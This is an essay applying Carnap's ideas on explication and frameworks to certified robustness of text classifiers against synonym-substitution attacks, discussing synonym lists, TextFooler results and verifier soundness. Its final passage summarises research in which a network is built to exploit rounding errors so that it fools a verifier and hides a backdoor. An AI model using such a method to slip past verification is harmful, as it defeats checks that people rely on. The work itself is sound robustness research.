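Voting also takes a lot of computation, usually around 2,000 runs of the model per input according to Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026). Their paper, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replaces the certificate with a quicker test, calibrated on sample inputs. In an experiment with images, the test needed one run where the full certificate needed 1,950, and it approved 56% of images where the full method certified 70%. The guarantee is weaker, because it limits only the average rate of wrong approvals, in this case to 5%, and gives no assurance about any particular input.

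### Newer bounds on the same lists

In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) calculate a limit on how fast each output of a network can change as each input number changes. They call the table of these limits a growth bound matrix. Suppose a word swap changes two input numbers by 0.1 and 0.3, and the limits for these inputs are 0.5 and 0.2. The output can then change by at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.11, so a score of 0.5 would stay at 0.39 or above. Bouri and Saoud penalise large limits during training, which makes the network less sensitive. For an LSTM that reads in both directions, this training takes 25 seconds per pass through the film reviews, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

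*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also limits the network's curvature, which is how fast its sensitivity changes. Its formula adds a curvature term to the earlier bound. This can't make the bound tighter for any given network, because the earlier bound already holds without the term. Any benefit has to come from training, where penalising curvature may produce a smoother network.

The headline results of both papers need careful reading. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on film reviews, but they also report the same number as accuracy under one specific attack. Accuracy under attack can be far higher than certified accuracy, as it was for the network that Jia and colleagues trained with randomly reworded copies of the training examples.

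Bouri and colleagues similarly claim 90.7% accuracy under attack for a CNN that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics, but they tested only texts that the network had already classified correctly. The network gets 63.3% of unaltered texts right, so about 57% of all texts would still be classified correctly under attack. For the older 2025 method they report 67.3%, the same figure as in the 2025 paper, which tested a random sample of texts. If that sample included texts the network already got wrong, the 2025 method did better than theirs.

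| Method | Rule for substitutes | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2019 | 8 nearest within a cut-off, then a language-model filter | Small CNN, LSTM and averaging networks | 74.2% certified on film reviews |
| Ye and colleagues, 2020 | Cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | CNN, BERT | 87.35% certified on film reviews |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Synonyms, with closer ones likelier in the vote | LSTM, BERT | 81.7% certified on average |
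| Bouri and Saoud, 2025 | 8 nearest within a distance of 0.5 | CNN, two-way LSTM and others | 84.3% under attack on film reviews |
| Bouri and colleagues, 2026 | 8 nearest within a distance of 0.5 | CNN, two-way LSTM | 90.7% under attack on Yahoo! texts already classified correctly |

The word lists have hardly changed since 2019, though the proofs have changed a good deal. The eight neighbours come from the 2018 attack, and the June 2026 paper still uses eight, citing Jia and colleagues. Both growth-bound papers describe the vectors only as GloVe, a standard collection. Since they follow Jia and colleagues, they presumably use the version that separates opposites, but they should specify this because the rule defines a guarantee. Some newer methods don't use synonym lists. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes one that covers all texts within a certain number of edits.

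The choice of synonym list can matter more than the choice of proof. Bouri and Saoud compared several defences for BERT on 500 film reviews, using an attack program called TextFooler. Their own method kept 90.6% accuracy and that of Zhang and colleagues 84.4%, but SAFER kept only 9.5%. An attacker restricted to SAFER's synonym lists couldn't have reduced a model with 87.35% certified accuracy to 9.5%. Unless the model Bouri and Saoud tested was very different, TextFooler must have used words that weren't on those lists, so the certificates could all have been correct without protecting against this attack.

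### How the lists differ from meaning postulates

A neighbour list resembles a set of meaning postulates in that someone adopts a written rule in advance, and the rule then settles every case.

The postulate that something is a film if and only if it is a movie holds in both directions, but the nearest-neighbour relation may hold in only one. If "film" is the nearest neighbour of "flick", but "film" has eight neighbours closer than "flick", the program will let "film" replace "flick" but not the reverse. SAFER avoids this because the angle between two vectors is the same in either order.

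One-way lists can cause trouble when a classifier is in use. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the defender sees only the text that arrives, which an attacker may already have changed. To trust the verdict, the defender needs a certificate that covers every original from which the text could have come. Suppose a reviewer wrote "flick", an attacker changed it to "film", and the list of substitutes for "film" does not include "flick". A certificate computed from the altered review could then be valid without covering the original. The defender has to reverse the lists, so that the set contains every word for which "film" is a permitted substitute.

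Unlike postulates with "if and only if", SAFER's synonym lists are not transitive, even though they work in both directions. For example, three word vectors of equal length could lie in a plane, with 30 degrees between the first and second and another 30 between the second and third. Each neighbouring pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 and passes the test. The first and third are 60 degrees apart, so their similarity is 0.5 and they fail.

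One could describe such a list in Carnap's terms by treating "is a permitted substitute for" as a relation and writing postulates for it. The builder would list the permitted pairs and omit any postulate that made the relation transitive. As with "feels warmer to the hand", there may be good reason to omit a rule that would suit another relation. But these postulates would be about words, not films. A person can infer "this is a movie" from "this is a film" and the film-and-movie postulate, but can infer nothing about any film from the fact that "movie" is a permitted substitute for "film". Even with a certificate, one learns only that the classifier assigns two texts the same label.

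A postulate also holds throughout a language, whereas Jia and colleagues draw up new lists for each review. As a substitute for "film", "movie" may pass the language-model test in one sentence and fail it in another. This is partly an advantage, because the test may exclude "movie" from "a film of grease". But each certificate belongs to one review, so a variant it covers may have no certificate of its own. The variant's lists may allow texts that the first certificate doesn't cover.

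Carnap's builder decides whether R should entail Bl after considering how he intends to use those two signs. Jia and colleagues chose a set of vectors, a number of neighbours, a distance and a filter, and their program used these to produce a pair they hadn't chosen themselves, with "toughest" as a replacement for "worst". The set is still definite and still stipulated, since a rule can settle cases its author never thought of. But the builder's intentions do less to explain why a pair is on the list. That explanation depends on the vectors, which record patterns in how people write. Carnap thought a builder could do without statistics on how people talk, but similar statistics determine nearly every entry here.

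A builder could read each of these entries and decide whether to keep it. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 25,611 words have at least one neighbour, so there are at most about 205,000 entries before the language-model filter. One person would need about 570 hours to review them at ten seconds each.

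## Explication as the replacement of a vague concept

Anyone reading those 205,000 entries would need a standard for deciding which to keep. Carnap's meaning postulates don't supply one, because a builder may adopt any postulate that earlier rules leave open. His theory of explication comes closer. An explication replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. The person making the replacement still chooses the new concept, but chooses it to do a job the old one did badly, and others can judge how well it does that job.

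Carnap gives his fullest account of explication in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which also appeared in Czech translation as *O explikaci* (1968). He discusses the concept of confirmation there. Scientists often say that an experiment confirms a theory, and understand one another well enough for simple purposes, but nobody had explained exactly what they mean.

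### Clarifying the old concept, then giving rules for the new one

The first step is to make clear which concept needs replacing. Carnap thought this mattered a great deal, even though nobody can define an inexact concept exactly. He complained that philosophers ask "What is justice?" or "What is causality?" and start answering at once. He wanted them to first give examples of the uses they did and did not have in mind. Someone explicating "salt" might say that they mean the word in its household sense, not its wider chemical sense. Someone explicating "true" might say that they mean the word as applied to statements and reports, not as in "a true friend". The explanation is good enough when a listener can predict how the speaker would apply the word in most simple, ordinary cases.

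This step can go wrong, as it did with the concept of confirmation. "The evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean that the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, so that its probability P(*H* | *E*) exceeds some threshold, or that the evidence makes the hypothesis likelier than it was, so that P(*H* | *E*) exceeds its earlier probability P(*H*). A test result that raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 20% confirms the diagnosis in the second sense, but not in the first if the threshold is 50%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, confusing the two senses can lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap later admitted that he had confused them in parts of the first edition.

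In the second step, the explicator lays down explicit rules for using the explicatum, often in the form of a definition. The rules have to connect the concept to whatever people want to apply it to, and for Carnap a bare set of axioms fails to do this. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic let a mathematician derive 3 + 2 = 5, but infinitely many structures satisfy them, and they don't fix what "5" means in "the number of fingers on my right hand is 5". Gottlob Frege's definitions do, because we can use them to translate that sentence into one with no arithmetical terms.

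Like Peano's axioms, the bachelor postulate does not fix what its terms mean, since it would hold equally well if they meant "cat" and "dog". Explication therefore requires more than postulates. A perturbation set meets this particular requirement easily because its rule applies directly to strings of words.

### The four criteria

Carnap gives four criteria for a good explicatum:

1. **Similarity.** People can use the explicatum in most of the cases in which they have used the explicandum. Carnap doesn't ask for close similarity and allows "considerable differences".
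2. **Exactness.** The rules for its use have an exact form, which gives the concept a place in a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
3. **Fruitfulness.** It helps people to formulate many universal statements. These are empirical laws if the concept is empirical, and theorems if it is logical.
4. **Simplicity.** It is as simple as the other three criteria permit. Carnap measures this by the form of its definition and by the form of the laws that contain it.

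An explicatum only has to meet these criteria to a sufficient degree, and it can be less similar to the explicandum if that makes it more exact or fruitful. Carnap ranks simplicity last because scientists have found many complicated concepts very useful, and he uses it only to choose between candidates that do about equally well on the other three criteria. He gives no weights for those three. In a reply to critics published in 1963, he wrote that the "only essential requirement" is that the explicatum be more precise than the explicandum, which is hard to reconcile with his own examples.

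### Fish without whales

According to Carnap, "fish" in everyday speech once meant roughly "animal that lives in water", so it covered whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with another, which Carnap calls Piscis to distinguish it from the old one. Piscis covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life.

According to Carnap, zoologists who stopped classifying whales as fish were changing a rule of language, not discovering that an earlier belief about whales was false. People who had called whales fish were applying their own concept correctly. The zoologists could have chosen a different concept, Piscis*, with an exact definition that still included whales and seals. To that extent, their choice of concept was a convention, like the decision about whether something must be black to count as a raven.

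But the zoologists had a reason for their choice that is missing from Carnap's raven example. Animals that meet the definition of Piscis have many other properties in common, whereas animals that merely live in water have few. This is a fact about animals that no convention could have created, and it lets zoologists state more general truths about Piscis than about Piscis*.

Österblom, in a doctoral thesis on explication, doubts that Piscis* could have been as exact as Carnap supposes, because some animals, such as the seals Carnap himself mentions, live in the sea only part of the time. If Österblom is right, Piscis was more exact than Piscis* as well as more fruitful, and the example is less purely a trade of similarity for fruitfulness than Carnap suggested.

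### Warmth and the thermometer

In Carnap's second example, people first sort things into hot, warm and cold, then compare them as warmer or cooler, and finally measure their temperature. Each new stage permits finer descriptions and, more importantly for Carnap, more comprehensive laws.

Similarity requires that in most cases, if *x* feels warmer than *y*, *x* has the higher temperature. Carnap describes an exception. Somebody enters a moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows the same temperature or a slightly lower one. People still accept temperature as a replacement for warmth, and the visitor says, "I thought the room was warmer, but I was wrong." The word "warmer" has changed its meaning from a comparison of sensations to a comparison of temperatures.

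Carnap doesn't require the converse, that if *x* does not feel warmer than *y*, its temperature is no higher. People usually can't feel small differences in temperature. Requiring objects that feel the same to have the same temperature would make the new concept more similar to the old one, but "same temperature" would then not be transitive, because one object can feel the same as each of two others that feel different from each other. No assignment of one number to each object could represent such a relation. Carnap himself objects that such a concept would complicate both measurement and the laws of heat.

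The success of the concept of temperature also depended on empirical facts. Carnap imagines that people had been able to measure the expansion of mercury but had found no important laws connecting it with anything else. They would then have rejected temperature as unfruitful and kept only an improved version of "warmer". He reports that this has happened in psychology, where researchers defined a quantity by an exact series of tests, then abandoned it when they failed to find the laws they expected.

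### Effective calculability

In the early 1930s, mathematicians could recognise a method of calculation when they saw one. To show that a problem had a method, they only had to produce it. But some suspected that certain problems had none, and proving this required a definition that covered every possible method.

The explicandum was the concept of an "effective" method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* stresses that "effective" is a term of art here. Roughly, a method is effective if a person with enough pencil, paper and time could carry it out by following a finite list of exact instructions, without ingenuity. Long multiplication qualifies, but "think of a proof" does not because it requires ingenuity.

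Mathematicians proposed several explicata. Neil Tennant describes Kurt Gödel's general recursive functions as starting from easy, familiar functions such as addition and multiplication and adding ways to combine functions already specified. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions and applying them to one another. Alan Turing reduced what a human clerk does when calculating to the operations of a simple machine. The machine reads one square of a tape at a time, may change the symbol there, moves to a neighbouring square, and enters one of a finite number of states. Tennant singles out Turing's explication for its "amazing conceptual economy".

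By 1937, Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing had proved that the three definitions pick out exactly the same functions, which strengthened confidence in all of them. If the old idea had been as loose as "fish", people who started from equations, from a notation and from a clerk's routine would probably have drawn its boundary in different places. Their agreement suggests that the boundary didn't come from the peculiarities of any one system. An earlier attempt, the class of primitive recursive functions, failed because it leaves out the Ackermann function, which anyone can calculate by following its rules.

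The agreement does not prove that the explicata capture the old idea. Mathematicians can compare exact definitions with each other, but not with an inexact idea, and all three definitions could share a mistake. Gödel was not persuaded until he saw Turing's account, which connects the definition to what a person does when calculating. The three definitions also describe different things, so at most one of them could be an analysis of what "calculable" had always meant, though all three can be satisfactory explicata.

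The agreement also has a practical benefit. San Mauro, in *Church-Turing Thesis, in Practice*, examines the custom of "proof by Church's Thesis", in which mathematicians describe an algorithm informally, usually without specifying a model of computation. Researchers who certify text classifiers need to be more explicit about their definitions, because their rules for synonyms produce different sets of synonyms.

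### Why there is no single correct explicatum

According to Carnap, a problem of explication has no uniquely correct answer because the explicator starts from an inexact concept and has to produce an exact one, which leaves no exact standard for checking the result. By contrast, "What is the product of 3 and 5?" is an exact question with an exact answer. Strictly speaking, Carnap says, it "makes no good sense" to ask whether an explication is right or wrong. We can ask only whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

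Several explicata of one concept can therefore exist side by side. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) gives the example of "berry", which botanists use in a sense that excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. That sense would be useless in a recipe, but cooks and botanists don't have to settle on one concept. Similarly, fishmongers can go on using "fish" as they always have, and the drafters of a treaty on hunting at sea might do better with something like Piscis*.

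Some explicata are nevertheless plainly bad. An explication of hardness that classifies diamonds as soft, for example, has failed. Brun holds that a single counterexample can be conclusive if the explicator has made handling that case correctly a condition of success.

### Disputes about similarity and exactness

Carnap's criteria of similarity and fruitfulness can conflict. Excluding whales makes Piscis less similar to "fish", but it also makes Piscis fruitful. Österblom quotes Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck, who call fruitfulness "ultimately the most significant requirement". If they are right, the conflict is inherent in the method. An explicatum that matched the old concept perfectly would reveal little new, while one that differed too much would be open to P. F. Strawson's objection that it changes the subject.

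One might call this a paradox or just a trade-off. Carnap can avoid outright contradiction because he doesn't require the two concepts to be identical. But he doesn't say how to weigh his four criteria against each other, so two people who accept them all can still disagree about how much similarity to give up.

Brun thinks the conflict is easier to manage if we understand similarity correctly. He describes explication as re-engineering, in which the new concept must serve certain functions of the old one. He argues that no general condition on extensions (the things a concept applies to) can express this requirement. The new concept may exclude clear cases of the old one, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. It may also cover more than the old one did, since physicists count rest as a velocity of zero.

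Nelson Goodman first noticed that even requiring the extensions to overlap is too strong. Ernst Zermelo explicated each number as the set whose only member is the number before it, and John von Neumann explicated it as the set of all smaller numbers. If 0 is the empty set ∅, then 1 is {∅} on both accounts, but 2 is {{∅}} for Zermelo and {∅, {∅}} for von Neumann. The number two can't be both, so the extension of at least one explicatum doesn't overlap with that of its explicandum. Yet 2 + 2 = 4 on either account, and which sets belong to 2 never comes up in arithmetic.

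Goodman proposed requiring sameness of structure instead, and Carnap agreed that this might often be a good requirement. Brun points out that Goodman meant it for whole systems of concepts, not for single ones. Brun himself proposes listing the contexts and purposes for which the new concept has to replace the old. This fits all of Carnap's examples but relies on informal judgement, as Brun accepts. It also allows a stricter standard where the purpose requires one. A perturbation set and the harmless rewordings it replaces both consist of texts, and a set that contained no harmless rewordings could not serve its purpose.

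Exactness is harder to defend as a goal in itself. Österblom quotes James Justus, who argues that precision matters because "it usually enhances fruitfulness", since vague concepts rarely appear in well-confirmed generalisations. On this view, the failed psychological tests were precise but lacked the fruitfulness that makes precision worthwhile. Österblom replies that the example concerns numerical concepts, and that a concept can be exactly defined without being numerical. That is true, but the tests also had exact rules, so they still show that exactness doesn't guarantee fruitfulness.

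Brun goes further and drops the demand for greater exactness. Piscis would be a better concept for zoologists even if it were just as vague as "fish", so he asks only that an explicatum be no vaguer than what it replaces. But he insists that its rules be unambiguous and consistent, with no trade-offs.

### Explicating "harmless rewording"

Brun turns Carnap's two steps into a procedure in which the explicator identifies the task, sets conditions of adequacy, introduces the explicatum and then assesses it. He illustrates this with the Mohs hardness scale. The task is to help people identify minerals, so "harder" concerns resistance to scratching, not to bending or breaking. The conditions are that diamonds come out harder than most minerals, and that "harder" is transitive and asymmetric. The explicatum is that *x* is harder than *y* if *x* scratches *y* and leaves a visible mark. It does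 well, with the minor flaw that some minerals resist scratching more in one direction than in another.

Someone building a text classifier could use Brun's recipe to explicate "harmless rewording", though Brun doesn't discuss classifiers. The builder would first have to state the classifier's task. Replacing "good" with "excellent" is harmless if the classifier only separates positive reviews from negative ones, but may not be if it predicts a rating out of five stars.

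The builder would also have to say whose reading counts. "People" is too vague an answer, because some readers take "a sick film" as high praise and others as a complaint, and a rewording that one group finds harmless may reverse the verdict for the other. The builder might choose the site's regular users or a panel of trained annotators.

In Brun's recipe, the builder also identifies the contexts in which the new concept has to agree with the old. For example, "cheap" and "inexpensive" should count as equivalent for tickets but not for special effects, and the builder can write both cases down in advance as tests. "Film" in the sense of a layer of grease hardly matters in a film review. The builder also has to decide on the new concept's structure. A nearest-neighbour list is neither symmetric nor transitive, and the builder should have a reason for accepting that.

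The purpose affects all these choices. If the aim is to protect a classifier from hostile writers, the set has to include the substitutions they would try, even if ordinary reviewers never use them. If the aim is only to treat honest reviewers alike, the set should follow how they actually vary their wording. The purpose also determines whether it is worse to leave out a harmless rewording or to let in a harmful one.

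Finally, the builder has to decide whether to keep the rule when readers disagree with it. People trust a thermometer over their own sense of warmth because temperature appears in so many scientific laws. Nobody has found comparable laws about the list of substitutions that allows "toughest" to replace "worst", so when readers object to that pair, the builder has good reason to change the list.

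## Certificates as truths within a framework

A reader who objects to replacing "worst" with "toughest" has given the builder a reason to change the list, but has not found a mistake in any proof. If the review has a certificate, the classifier still returns the same verdict with either word. Carnap's principle of tolerance helps explain how the objection can be fair and the proof still valid, as does his distinction between questions asked within a framework and questions about whether to adopt it. Carnap never discussed anything like a certificate, so using these ideas to defend certificates extends his views.

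### The principle of tolerance

In the early twentieth century, mathematicians disagreed about which methods of proof to allow. Intuitionists, led by L. E. J. Brouwer, refused to accept that a number with a certain property exists until somebody could show how to find one. Classical mathematicians also accepted a proof that denying the existence of such a number leads to a contradiction.

In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), Carnap built Language I, which met several of the intuitionists' demands, and Language II, which was for classical mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology*, the only existence statements provable in Language I have a finite limit. An example is "There is a prime number no greater than 10", for which one can find an instance by checking the cases one by one. "There is a prime number", with no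 limit, is provable in Language II but is not a well-formed sentence of Language I. Language II can express more of mathematics and physics, but in Language I a definite procedure settles whether any of its predicates applies.

Carnap's principle of tolerance allows anyone to build whatever language they like, without having to show that it is the correct one, provided they state its rules clearly when they want to discuss it. "It is not our business to set up prohibitions, but to arrive at conventions," he wrote. He compared the situation to geometry, where Euclidean and non-Euclidean systems exist side by side. He wanted mathematicians to stop arguing about what numbers are really like and ask instead how they wished to set up their language and what would follow from each choice.

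By this standard, a list of eight nearest neighbours and a list of all words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 follow two conventions, and neither has to be a mistake. But the builder must state the rule. Describing a paper's word vectors only as GloVe does not meet this requirement.

### Internal and external questions

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) wrote that when people start to talk about a new kind of thing, such as numbers or properties, they adopt a framework of new expressions and rules for using them. He thought the two essential steps were to introduce a general term, such as "number", and variables, which let people make statements about all numbers or some numbers.

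People can then ask internal questions, which they phrase in the new expressions and answer by following the rules. In the everyday language of things, Carnap's examples include "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" and "Did King Arthur actually live?", which people answer using observation or historical evidence. In the language of numbers, an example is whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, which people can answer by logic alone.

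External questions, such as whether the world of things is real or whether there really are numbers, concern the framework as a whole. As an internal question, "Are there numbers?" has a trivial answer, because five is a number. Philosophers who debate it at length must therefore mean something else. Carnap imagined one philosopher who believes that numbers exist and another who denies it, and could think of no evidence that both would regard as relevant. He concluded that they were not disagreeing about a fact, at least until they agreed on what would count as evidence. That left the practical question of whether to adopt the language.

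A certificate fits this pattern fairly well. Its framework contains the rule for *B*, a complete specification of the classifier *f*, and enough mathematics to reason about both. "Variant of *x*" is the general term, and *x′* is a variable that ranges over variants. The framework introduces no new kind of thing, since variants are only strings of words, but it determines which strings count as variants.

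"The model is constant on *B*(*x*)" is then an internal claim. It follows logically from the rule and the specification, much as "if Bb then not Mb" follows from the bachelor postulate, and no step of the proof mentions meaning. A critic can refute the claim by finding a member of *B*(*x*) that receives a different verdict, or undermine the proof by finding a gap in it. The objection that "cheap" and "inexpensive" differ in meaning does neither, even if it is true. Doubts about synonymy affect only the external claim that *B* is the right set. If the builder asserts only the internal claim, Quine could reject synonymy altogether and still accept the certificate.

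This defence requires a framework to have explicit rules. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, describes an influential interpretation by the philosopher Matti Eklund, on which a framework is just a natural language such as English. On that reading, a certificate would have no framework of its own to protect it from disputes about English. But even if Eklund is right about Carnap, the rules that define a perturbation set are explicit, so the builder can keep the distinction.

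Carnap made a related complaint that some readers thought they could refute his theory of propositions by attacking the informal remarks he had added to make it easier to follow. He compared these readers to people who criticised the picture of light as vibrations in an ether and believed they had refuted the physics. Ye and colleagues' remark that their variants mean the same to human readers has a similar status, because their theorem doesn't depend on it. But Carnap could tell his readers to ignore his remarks if they found them unhelpful. The builder of a certified classifier can't dismiss Ye and colleagues' remark so easily, because a customer who buys the classifier probably does so because of that remark.

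### One certificate in three wordings

A builder who reports only that "the classifier is robust" therefore omits most of the information. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between a target, which is supposed to stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. A claim of robustness also needs a domain (which changes to the modifier count) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). They observe that people call a coffee machine robust without saying which conditions it can withstand, and that this makes the idea hard to test.

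In the earlier example of a three-word review with nine allowed words at each position, the target is the classifier's verdict, the modifier is the wording, and the domain is the set of 729 texts. The tolerance is zero because the verdict may not change. The same is true of a certificate based on sampling.

The builder could announce the result in at least three ways:

| Wording | What it assumes beyond the proof | What could refute it |
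|---|---|---|
| "The verdict is the same on all 729 texts that the published rule generates from this review." | Nothing about language | One of the 729 texts |
| "The verdict is robust to synonym substitution." | The set contains every text that results from exchanging synonyms | A synonym missing from the list |
| "The verdict is robust to changes that keep the meaning." | The set contains every text with the same meaning | Any paraphrase outside the set |

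The builder proved only what the first wording states. If the list omits a synonym that would change the verdict, the second wording is false, though the first is still true. Nearly half of the words in the vocabulary of Jia and colleagues have no listed substitutes, and presumably some of those words have synonyms.

Words on the list that are not synonyms don't have this effect. If the classifier gives the same verdict on all 729 texts, it gives the same verdict on those that contain only real synonyms, however many others the set includes. Including "toughest" does require the classifier to treat it like "worst" even where it should not, which is a reason to choose a different set but not to doubt the second wording.

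The third wording is much stronger than the second because it covers changes to the order and number of words. Word-by-word substitution can't turn "I would recommend this film to anyone" into "Everybody should see it", since the first has seven words and the second has four. A proof about lists of single-word substitutes therefore doesn't cover such cases.

A builder might try to make the stronger wordings true by enlarging *B*(*x*) to include every text that any reasonable person would say means the same as *x*. The exact boundary of synonymy would then no longer matter, because the set would contain all the disputed cases. But nobody has a rule that generates all these texts. And if some reasonable people see no difference between special effects that look cheap and ones that look inexpensive, the classifier would have to ignore a difference that other readers consider important.

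Defining "synonym" in the small print as "word on the list" would be easier and would make the second wording true, but most readers would still take the word in its ordinary sense. Carnap avoided the same confusion by calling the zoologists' concept Piscis instead of "fish". Using "listed substitution" instead of "synonym" would avoid it here.

Carnap ended his 1950 essay by asking philosophers to make assertions cautiously and examine them critically, but to tolerate whatever forms of language people find useful. That tolerance applies to the builder's adoption of *B*, but the announcement is an assertion, so the builder must be able to support all of it.

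### Evidence for a practical choice

Separating the two questions protects the proof, but all the doubt then falls on the choice of *B*. If calling that choice practical exempted it from criticism, a builder could dismiss any complaint about a list by saying it was only a convention.

Carnap distinguished three things that someone might mean by asking whether there are really space-time points. The question may be internal, asked within the framework, and then its answer is trivial. It may mean "Shall we introduce this way of speaking?", which calls for a decision. Or it may mean "Are our experiences such that this way of speaking will be useful?", which is a question of fact, though its answer is a matter of degree.

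The question "Is *B* the right set?" divides in the same way. Whether a particular text belongs to *B*(*x*) is an internal question that the rule settles. Adopting *B* is a decision. Whether adopting it would protect the classifier against the rewordings people actually use is a question of fact, and a builder can be wrong about it.

Carnap gave one example in which mathematics guides such a choice and another in which observation does. Physicists could locate events with rational numbers alone, since every measurement produces one. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is not rational, so ordinary geometry would become very complicated without the real numbers. The choice of three spatial dimensions depends more on experience. If investigators confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that a ball had moved out of a sealed box at a séance, using four might be advisable,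 though the evidence would not require the change.

Mathematics can also guide the choice of a perturbation set. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) considers models that, whenever they give a certain output on one input, also give it on every relevantly similar input. He notes that "relevantly similar" depends on context, and suggests synonymy as one interpretation for language models. If chains of relevantly similar inputs connect all inputs, such a model must give that output on every input or on none. This generalizes the problem of chains of swaps that lead from "a good film" to "a bad film". A builder whose list connects all texts in this way must change the list or accept fewer certificates.

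Observation also bears on the choice of list. The attack program TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended with SAFER to 9.5%, which gave builders who worry about attackers a reason to consider longer lists.

A further problem is that comparing explicata is an external question, as Howard Stein, a philosopher of physics, pointed out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one has to ask this question in a language other than that of any of the candidates. Suppose one builder defines "harmless rewording" by the eight-neighbour list and another by cosine similarity. Each can truthfully say, in their own terms, that their set contains all and only the harmless rewordings. To decide which set is better, they need a language that describes both sets and something independent of them, such as the changes attackers made last year. English with some statistics would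 be enough.

The original difficulty can return in this outer language. If the builders ask which set comes closer to containing exactly the texts that mean the same, they again need to know what sameness of meaning is. They can avoid this by asking which set includes more of last year's attacks. The relocation objection is therefore correct that the choice needs a standard from outside the framework, but that standard doesn't have to be synonymy. The builders would still need to explain why last year's attacks are a good standard for their purpose.

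Some philosophers think Carnap was not entitled to call some choices of framework better than others. Alexander George argues that, on Carnap's view, facts can bear rationally on a question only within an adopted framework, so deliberation about which framework to adopt has at best a "non-rational influence". Florian Steinberger suspects an infinite regress, in which choosing each framework requires another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers both with another idea of Stein's, that knowledge and values continually adjust to each other and neither has final authority.

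Stein's answer describes quite well what a builder does. After an attack, the builder lengthens the list, which makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary reviews, so the builder has to reconsider how much protection is worth. With more data, the builder can measure the loss of accuracy more precisely, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it.

### Gödel's objection

Gödel raised a different objection to the principle of tolerance. He wrote a paper for a volume on Carnap that appeared in 1963, but he withdrew it, and it wasn't published until 1995. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that if mathematics is only a convention, adopting it should not commit anyone to a claim about the world. But every sentence follows from an inconsistent set of rules, including sentences about the weather. So we have to know that the rules are consistent before we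 can call them a mere convention.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes it hard to show that mathematics is a convention. A consistent system that contains enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The proof requires a stronger system, whose consistency is then in question too. Either we need an endless series of proofs, or we accept some mathematics without having shown that it is a convention.

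Carnap knew of this difficulty. He had proved Language II consistent, but only by using a richer language, and he said that the proof did not give "absolute certainty". Steve Awodey and André Carus reply on his behalf that the rules need only be consistent, whether or not we can prove it, and that if a contradiction appears, we change them. They also argue that tolerance was a policy Carnap recommended, not a thesis he had to prove. Michael Potter and Yemima Ben-Menahem think that Gödel's refutation succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the reply, though Carus co-wrote the article.

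Gödel's demand for proof seems too strong, because mathematicians use set theory without a proof that it is consistent, but a builder can run into the danger he described. The rule for *B* is safe by itself, since any list of word pairs generates some set of texts. Suppose the builder also stipulates that no listed swap changes the correct verdict. If a chain of swaps leads from "a good film" to "a bad film", this stipulation implies that both deserve the same verdict, which is false. A convention that looks harmless would then have factual consequences, as with Carnap's two rules for "magnetic". The first of the three wordings avoids this risk because it includes no claim about correct verdicts.

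### Sound verifiers and rounding errors

The program that produces certificates, called a verifier, raises a similar question. A verifier is sound if it never issues a certificate for a false claim. As with consistency, the truth of a certificate depends on whether the verdict really is constant, not on whether anyone has proved the verifier sound. But Carnap could adopt a language and wait to see whether a contradiction turned up, whereas a builder who issues a certificate asks people to rely on it immediately, so those people need good reason to trust the verifier beforehand.

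Many verifiers treat a network as a mathematical function that uses exact numbers, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds them. This difference gives some practical importance to a dispute about what robustness is. Freiesleben and Grote consider it a causal notion, partly because researchers experiment on physical implementations of models. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, object that the connection can also be deductive, and that it would be strange to say that changing an assumption causes a theoretical result to change. Their objection fits a verifier's proof, which is a deduction about a function, but a user has a causal question about what will happen when a machine processes a review.

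A certificate that is correct for exact arithmetic can be wrong for the computer that runs the classifier. The common 32-bit number format cannot represent 16,777,217, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format gets 16,777,216 again. Suppose a classifier adds 16,777,216 to a word's score, subtracts the same number, and returns a positive verdict if the result is above zero. With exact arithmetic, a word that scores 2 and a substitute that scores 1 both receive a positive verdict, so a verifier that ignores rounding certifies that the substitution preserves the verdict. On the computer, the original word's result is 2 but the substitute's is 0, so the verdict changes.

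Researchers have produced such failures deliberately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia (not involved in the film-review experiments) and Martin Rinard found inputs to image classifiers that broke a verifier's guarantees. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed a network that used rounding errors to mislead a verifier, and showed that an attacker could hide a backdoor this way. Making tiny changes to the network's weights stopped their attack, but they expected others to be possible.

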